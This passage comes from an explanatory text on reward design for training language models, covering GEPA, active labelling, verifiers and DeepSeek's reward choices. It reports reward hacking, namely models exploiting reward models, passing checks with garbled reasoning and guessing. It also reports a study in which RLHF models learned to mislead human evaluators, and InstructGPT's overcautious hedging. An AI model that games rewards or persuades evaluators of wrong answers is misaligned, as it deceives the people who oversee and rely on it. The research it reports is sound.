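A judge that scored each step of an answer would give the learner more information and make credit assignment easier, as the trainer does in the five-squares example. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and adds the judge's estimate of the learner's progress to the environment reward, without first fitting a reward model to the task.

On a simulated robot task with a bottle of ketchup, a learner given only the final reward needed 1.8 times as many training steps to reach success rates between 20 and 60 per cent as the learner that also had the judge's scores. The learner with the scores also finished with a higher success rate, 76 per cent. The gain for language model reasoning was much smaller, apparently about 1.1 times. Someone also has to choose how much weight to give the judge's scores relative to the environment reward, and this same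 choice made adding feedback to the reward unreliable in Knox and Stone's tests.

DeepSeek decided against using learned reward models to score either whole answers or single steps in reasoning problems. Its researchers had seen language models exploit reward models in long training runs, and retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing. They also point out that a reasoning model often revises what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final result. Penalizing a wrong first guess could discourage the model from guessing, checking and then correcting itself.

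### Written criticism

A reward of 0 for a long answer doesn't show which step was wrong, just as the lock shows an error only after the last choice. Programs often produce messages that locate the fault. A compiler, for example, reports the line that failed and the reason, but ordinary reinforcement learning reduces that report to a 0.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep the text. Their method doesn't change the model's weights. It improves the written instructions that the model receives with each task:

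1. The model attempts a few tasks with the current instructions.
2. A program scores each attempt and returns the reasons as text, such as an error message or a list of the requirements that the answer missed.
3. A second language model reads the instructions, the attempts and the criticism, works out what went wrong and writes new instructions.
4. If the new instructions do better on the same few tasks, the method tests them on a larger set and adds them to a pool.

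The next round starts from a set of instructions in the pool that did best on at least one task. Choosing among these sets gained 12 points on average over four benchmarks, compared with 6 for always starting from the best set overall, because the search was less likely to get stuck on one idea.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. GRPO had 24,000 attempts on each benchmark.

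| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts allowed for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting outside help without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
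| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average. It used most of its attempts to test new instructions and needed only 79 to 737 of them to produce the criticism it learned from.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues note that such training often uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, and R1-Zero used millions. On the instruction-following benchmark, GRPO did worse than the untrained model, which suggests it had hardly begun to learn. The count of attempts also leaves out the work of the second model that writes GEPA's instructions. On competition mathematics, GRPO won by 6 points even with so few attempts. Better instructions can point a model to an approach it has overlooked, but they probably can't replace practice at long calculations. For example, GEPA's instructions for document search told the model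 to look for the missing facts instead of repeating the question.

The written lessons also worked for a different learner. Agrawal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini instructions they had developed on Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose by 9 points. Instructions developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised its score by 12 points. Advice in plain language suits any learner that can read and follow it, whereas reward for a Q-learner has to suit its step size and discount rate.

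### What developers know about the learner

InstructGPT's contractors needed no knowledge of reinforcement learning. They had detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but their job was only to work out what the user wanted and decide which answer met that need best. The developers can use what they know of the learner to choose which problems to set and which answers to show the labellers. But they mostly go by how the model performs, so they know far less about the learner than a white-box teacher, who can calculate the effect of every lesson.

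The simplest thing for a trainer to know is the model's pass rate on each problem. GRPO learns nothing from the accuracy reward when all 16 answers to a problem are correct or all are wrong. This happens 85 per cent of the time at a pass rate of 1 per cent, 19 per cent of the time at 10 per cent, and almost never at 50 per cent. Developers can therefore reduce computation by leaving out problems that are far too easy or too hard.

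Wang and colleagues tested a related rule. They trained their small model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each one varied during training. They then trained a larger model on the top 16. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 22.4 to 42.5 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent after training on 16 random problems and 42.8 per cent after training on the full set.

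Choosing problems by their ranking instead of at random gained about 2 points, and the random problems did better on two of the six tests. Producing the ranking also took about half a million attempts. But a ranking made with one model helped another, so a rough idea of which problems are learnable may be enough. Wang and colleagues say that their rule is not necessarily the best one, and single problems from the middle and bottom of the ranking often worked nearly as well as those from the top. Two problems were clear exceptions, raising MATH500 accuracy by only 9 and 18 points, compared with 28 or more for every other problem. The model's answers to these two were almost never marked correct, because one problem was too hard and the other had a wrong reference answer.

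Larger savings come from asking labellers about the learner's current answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from the earlier model that had learned by imitation, so the reward model saw few of the answers that reinforcement learning later produced. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a report from Google DeepMind, measured what this costs. They started from Gemma, a model with nine billion parameters, and compared several ways of using labels:

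- The offline method collects all the labels on the starting model's answers, then fits a reward model and trains on it.
- The online method updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so each new question is about the current model's answers.
- The third method also keeps track of how uncertain the reward model is, and uses this to decide which two of 16 answers to ask about.

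The third method did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the offline method did with 200,000. If a comparison costs 67 cents (two minutes at $20 an hour), that saves about $120,000. Extrapolating from their results, Asghari and colleagues expect their method to do as well with a million comparisons as the offline method would with a billion.

In this experiment, a larger reward model fitted to real human choices took the place of human labellers and also scored the results. It sampled its choices using the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so its errors were exactly the kind that the learner's reward model assumed. Real labellers also make systematic errors, and a method that adapts quickly to their choices may also quickly learn those errors.

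Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, studied only how to choose which answers to label. Using uncertainty estimates to choose them, they matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. Their two new methods favour pairs in which one answer looks much better than the other. Such pairs are easy to predict and add little to a reward model, so the best pairs for fitting a reward model may not be the best for improving the language model.

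### Answers that persuade

The argument for ignorant trainers assumes that they can tell better actions from worse ones, which is easy in the five-square example. Mistakes are much harder to see in a long, fluent answer about something the labeller doesn't know well.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two kinds of reward on question answering and programming. A model trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators that its answers were right even when they were wrong. A model rewarded only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, was right more often, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. This reward ignored the explanations, so they were often unconvincing and evaluators chose "unsure".

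A developer who can check a model's answers should not rely on human approval alone. Adding labellers wouldn't help much, because a persuasive answer can mislead all of them. But a correct answer without an explanation isn't much use to someone who has to decide whether to trust the model, so people should also judge the explanation.

Labellers can also follow their instructions too closely. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT became too cautious. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that too many factors were involved to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the labellers' preference for hedged answers.

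### Wrong answers that pass

Checking programs also make mistakes. The reference answer to Wang and colleagues' sail problem was 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 58 per cent of its attempts and got no reward for those answers. Wang and colleagues changed the reference answer to see how much the error mattered.

| Reference answer | Accuracy on MATH500 |
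|---|---|
| 12.8, slightly wrong | 74.8% |
| 12.7, correct | 73.4% |
| 4, wrong, but an answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| 929,725, wrong and out of reach | 64.4% |
| No reward for any answer | 65.4% |

A small error did no harm. An impossible reference answer had about the same effect as no reward, because the model never received any. The worst case was a wrong answer that the model could reach, because training then rewarded bad reasoning.

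Even when the reference answer is correct, comparing a model's answer with it checks only the end of the solution. Late in training on the sail problem, the model's reasoning mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages, and it still passed. Its answers to other problems stayed readable. A model can also pass multiple-choice questions, of which DeepSeek used 22,000, by guessing. If it works out the answer 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, it passes 40 per cent of the time, and half of those passes are lucky guesses.

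Developers can make the checks stricter. For its programming problems, DeepSeek had a language model write candidate test cases, then discarded any that known correct programs failed. From the rest, it selected tests that caught errors in known incorrect programs. This removes many loopholes, but a program that is wrong in a new way can still pass, because developers chose the tests using earlier incorrect programs.

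A formal proof is harder to fake. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model on the verifier's results, using about 200,000 verifier calls. The average reward on problems outside the training set rose sharply to 0.58 after 430 steps. Later, the reward on the training problems rose faster than the reward on the others, a sign of over-optimisation. Even a checker that accepts only valid proofs can't prevent a model from overfitting to its training problems. The paper adds that a higher reward alone doesn't show that the model is better at verification.

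### Tasks without a checker

Many requests to language models have no correct answer to check. About 57 per cent of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were for classification or question answering. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training because a program can't easily tell whether an ordinary written proof is valid. *ReSyn* and similar projects generate new puzzles together with their verifiers, which adds checkable tasks but doesn't produce a verifier for a good letter or a tactful reply.

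For such tasks developers still use reward models, though the judgements don't have to come from people. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 for general use and needed a reward for helpfulness. It had its own earlier language model compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that the better answers weren't longer overall than the worse ones, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward length. Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than hiring labellers, but the reward model can inherit the judge's mistakes.

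DeepSeek used the preference reward sparingly. In one experiment, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the learner got worse at programming contests. R1 therefore learned from checkable rewards throughout the 1,700 steps of its last training stage, and from preference rewards only in the final 400. On the robots, the trainer's influence came first and faded, because the designers had more trust in the camera-based measure of success. DeepSeek also trusted the checkable reward more, but it added the preference reward last and briefly, to adjust how the model answers without giving it time to learn to exploit the helpfulness model.
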